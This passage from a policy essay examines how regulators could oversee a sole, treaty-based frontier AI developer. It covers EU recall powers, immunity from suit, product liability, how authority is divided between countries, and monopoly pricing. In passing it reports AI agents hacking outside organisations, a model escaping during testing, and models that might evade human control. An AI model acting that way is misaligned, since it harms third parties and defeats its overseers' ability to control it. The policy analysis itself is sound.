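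France's nuclear regulator also had an easier decision than an AI regulator would. ITER supplies no electricity, so the regulator could delay it for years without cutting off any customers.

### Powers over released models today

The European Commission's AI Office has the broadest powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, inspect their source code and require developers to reduce risks. As a last resort, it can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

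The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after OpenAI's AI agents had been involved in security incidents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews asked whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In late November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked the two companies for more details (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission therefore has a legal power to recall models, but these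 cases have not yet tested it.

The AI Act would probably cover the exclusive developer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text, in which a "provider" can be a public authority or any "other body". The Act exempts international organisations only when they use AI for police or judicial cooperation with Europe. A model counts as released on the market only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so the developer's best argument would be that its supply was not commercial. That might work if it gave the model only to governments, but would be very unlikely to work if it sold subscriptions. Offering the model free of charge would not be enough by itself.

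Orders to change or stop a service are more useful than fines against the developer. A laboratory funded by government contributions may have very little turnover, so the maximum fine could be €15 million, and the member governments would have to pay it. A fine imposed by France would come partly out of the French budget.

National authorities in the EU cannot recall a general-purpose model themselves, but they supervise many of the products that companies build on one. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole charge of products built by the model's own developer, with exceptions that include regulated goods such as medical devices. A national health authority could therefore still act against a developer's diagnostic tool. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendments postponed the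 AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems until 2027 or 2028, so the authority would have to rely mostly on older medical-device law until then.

In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. The EU's data-protection board accepts that the General Data Protection Regulation does not override the immunities of international organisations, so a similar order might not bind the exclusive developer. But the regulation expressly lets an authority suspend the flow of personal data *to* an international organisation. The Italian authority could therefore forbid a hospital in Milan, which has no immunity, to send patients' records to the developer.

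From 9 December 2026, people in the EU will also have a stronger right to compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date. A person injured by a defective product has to prove that the defect existed and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume either the defect or the causal link when the technology makes proof too difficult. The July amendments did not postpone the directive, although it depends on each country passing its own law.

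The directive also lets the victim sue the company whose product contains a defective component. If the exclusive developer's model makes a medical device give dangerous advice, the patient can sue the device maker. The device maker would normally recover the money from the developer, but if the developer had immunity, the device maker would have to bear the loss or insure against it.

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, so its regulators act on particular uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration can keep diagnostic software off the market. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices, and in 2021 it made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from customers' pictures. The commission's main statute covers "persons, partnerships, or corporations", which does not obviously include an international laboratory.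 Victims can also sue. In a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let the family argue that Character.AI's chatbot was a defective product.

### Immunity from suit

States give international organisations immunity so that no single member can control them through its courts. This immunity can also prevent people harmed by an organisation from suing it. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and about 10,000 people died in the epidemic. The UN rejected the victims' claims, and in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016) an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit because the UN had not waived its immunity.

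The agreement on ITER's immunities allows few exceptions. A person hit by an ITER lorry can sue the organisation, but one injured by its reactor generally needs ITER's consent to sue. The founding treaty requires ITER to compensate people "appropriately" when it is legally liable, but the Council must approve the arrangements unanimously. Victims could not seek compensation from the members instead, because the members are not liable for ITER's actions.

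ITER's immunity also limits what regulators can do. ITER must obey French safety law, but without a waiver of immunity, French courts cannot seize its property to enforce a debt and officials cannot use coercive measures against it. The hold point worked because ITER needed permission to proceed and complied when the regulator refused.

American law gives international organisations less protection. The United States did not join ITER's agreement on immunities and relies on a 1945 statute. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this statute gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover lawsuits over commercial activity. Fishermen and farmers in India had sued an arm of the World Bank for financing a polluting power station. They eventually lost because lower courts found that the conduct they complained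 of had mostly taken place in India. An American harmed by a model trained abroad might face the same objection. A treaty could also give the exclusive developer fuller immunity than the statute does.

When an international organization claims immunity, European judges consider whether the people suing it have another way to seek a remedy. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights let the European Space Agency keep its immunity from two workers' claims, partly because they could go to the agency's own appeals board. An AI treaty that granted immunity and offered victims no such alternative would be easier to challenge.

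The simplest solution is for the treaty to waive immunity in advance for harm from released models and for orders by named regulators. Waiving it case by case would be much weaker. Under ITER's treaty, immunity must be waived where it would obstruct justice, but only if the Council unanimously finds that a waiver would not harm the organisation's interests. Under a similar rule, one government could block a lawsuit by a patient harmed by a released model.

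A second method is for the developer to train models and a separate national company to offer them to the public. Brazil's company, for example, would have no immunity, so Brazilian officials could inspect, fine or close it. Similarly, employees of outside contractors working at the ITER site remain subject to ordinary French law. However, a company with few assets could go bankrupt after the first large claim, and it could not correct a fault in weights that it did not control. National law should require the company to hold enough capital or insurance, and the treaty should require the developer to give it safety data and fixes.

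Insurance would pay victims without a dispute over immunity, if insurers were willing to sell it. Grammatico-Vidal noted in 2009 that insurers refuse to cover unlimited nuclear damage unless a special liability law applies. They might well set the same condition for a model with a billion users, since one fault could produce claims in many countries at once.

Governments solved this for ordinary nuclear power by directing all claims to one defendant. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a power station pays for an accident even if a supplier caused it. Victims do not have to prove fault, one court hears the claims, and the operator must carry insurance. In exchange, the law may limit how much the operator pays and how long it remains liable. The convention defined nuclear fuel in terms of fission, the process that ordinary reactors use, so it did not cover ITER, a fusion reactor.

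Making the developer solely liable would suit accidents in which the model itself does something dangerous, such as breaking into other computers. Victims would know whom to sue, and the developer could not blame its chip supplier. It would work badly for everyday mistakes. A hospital that used the model to set drug doses, despite the developer's warning, would have much less reason to be careful if patients could sue only the developer. The treaty could limit sole liability to accidents caused by the model's own dangerous actions and leave everyday mistakes to ordinary law.

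### Four ways to divide the authority

Suppose a company builds a tool on the developer's model to help emergency doctors decide which patients with chest pain to send home. In both Japan and Brazil, doctors working alone miss 50 of every 1,000 heart attacks. With the tool, they miss 30 in Japan but 90 in Brazil, perhaps because the model learned from few Brazilian medical records. Brazil's health regulator wants to stop doctors using the tool and Japan's wants to let them continue, and each is right for its own country's patients.

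With full national authority, each country sets its own rules. Brazil, for example, can ban the tool or the whole model. The danger is that officials who are short of time or expertise will ban too much, and that companies will need separate approval in every member state.

Under mutual recognition, Japan's approval would also be valid in Brazil, so Brazil would need an exception to stop the tool. The EU's AI Act has such an exception, which lets a national authority immediately restrict an AI system it finds dangerous. Other EU countries then have three months to object. If one does, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified, and can make the other countries adopt it or the first country lift it. Neither outcome would work here, because only Brazil needs a ban.

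A central office that makes one decision for all countries makes the same mistake more often if it looks only at the total number of missed heart attacks. If Brazil and Japan each have 1,000 heart attacks, the tool misses 120 and doctors would have missed 100, so the office refuses the tool and Japan loses something useful. If Japan has 3,000 instead, the tool misses 180 and doctors would have missed 200, so the office approves it, even though the tool misses 40 more heart attacks in Brazil than doctors would have.

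Fourth, a central office could approve the model while each country controls its uses. Brazil would stop the tool, Japan would keep it, and Brazilian banks could go on using the same model. European drug regulation already works partly this way. In April 2021 the EU's medicines agency judged that the benefits of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine outweighed its risks. A week later Denmark stopped using it because of rare blood clots.

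| Allocation | Who could stop the chest-pain tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full national authority | Each country, for itself | Duplicated tests; bans that are too broad |
| Mutual recognition | Each country for a time, then a joint decision | One answer for countries with different results |
| One central approval | The central office only | Local harm disappears in the average |
| Central approval of the model, national control of uses | Each country, for itself | Some dangers do not depend on the use |

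The last arrangement has a gap, because a general chatbot has no fixed use. After Brazil bans the tool, a man with chest pain can describe his symptoms to the ordinary version of the model and get the same bad advice. Brazil would therefore also need power over the company that runs the chatbot there. It could order the company to answer such questions by telling people to call an ambulance, which would not require changing the model's weights.

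### A regulator with only one supplier

Denmark was able to drop AstraZeneca's vaccine because it had two others, as its officials said at the time. When the American government cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, customers could go to OpenAI or Google. Under a monopoly, a regulator that withdrew the only frontier model would leave hospitals, banks and power companies with older or smaller models. The regulator would be under heavy pressure not to act, as it would be if it considered suspending the developer's licence, and the developer would know this.

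To relieve some of that pressure in advance, the treaty could require the developer to keep its previous model running for a year after each new release, and national law could make hospitals practise switching back. This helps if the fault is new, but not if both models learned from the same flawed data, as the Brazilian example suggests they might. Two separate teams inside the developer, using different data and methods, would give regulators a better substitute, though at a much higher cost.

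The other difficulty with a single supplier is judging whether its price is reasonable. Suppose the developer spends $20 billion a year on training and $5 billion on running its models. If it charged users only the running cost, governments would have to pay for the training. If it charged users for both, the price would be five times the running cost. Either price might be reasonable, but there would be no competitor's price to compare it with.

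EU competition law forbids a dominant company from charging unfair prices or, in some circumstances, refusing to supply a customer. It also applies to state monopolies, unless it would prevent them from carrying out the public task the state has given them. Whether it applies to an international organisation depends on what the organisation is doing. In 1994 the Court of Justice held that Eurocontrol, which manages European air traffic, was exercising public authority and not running a business, so the competition rules did not cover it. The developer would probably fall under those rules when it sold access to a model, but not when it decided which safety tests a model must pass.

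American law would help less with prices, because it lets a lawful monopolist charge high prices. The Supreme Court said so in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), where it was also reluctant to make monopolists deal with their rivals. To limit prices, Congress would need to create a regulator like those for electricity companies.

The treaty could settle more of this than competition law can. ITER must try to license the inventions it brings into the project to all its members on equal terms for commercial use. Licensing to companies from other countries depends on rules that the members adopt unanimously. An AI treaty could promise equal access and set a formula for the price. It would also have to set the order in which countries are served when chips are short, because equal terms are of little use to a country served last.

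### Central and national control

The best argument for central control is that few people know how to test a frontier model. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. If the EU has trouble finding those staff, most countries could not test the models properly. National control also gives little protection against a model that can attack computers abroad. Withdrawing it in Brazil would not protect Brazilian banks if it were still running in Japan.

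Enforcement can also be uneven when it is split among many national offices. Christoph contrasts European data-protection law, which authorities in 27 countries have enforced at different speeds and with different resources, with the AI Office, which fines developers directly.

The argument for national control is that the governments supervising a central office would also own the developer. They would have paid for the model, promised it to their voters and perhaps built public services around it. ITER's owners also wanted their reactor finished, and the French regulator, which had no stake in the schedule, publicly reported the project's weak safety culture. If a central office missed a fault, every country would be exposed to it. National regulators also see local failures first, and citizens can challenge their decisions in courts they know.

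Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different dangers. A central office should judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might evade human control, because the answer is the same in every country. National regulators should judge medical advice, lending and the handling of personal data, where the answer often varies by country. The central office would still need inspectors who are independent of the developer's board.

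Each country should also be able to suspend the whole model on its own territory for a short time, say 30 days, without anyone else's approval. A government might abuse this power by inventing a safety problem during a dispute over prices, so it should have to publish its evidence and let the national company challenge the order in court. Officials could enforce the suspension against that company and local cloud providers even if the developer kept its immunity. Hospitals would need to have a replacement ready before a suspension began.
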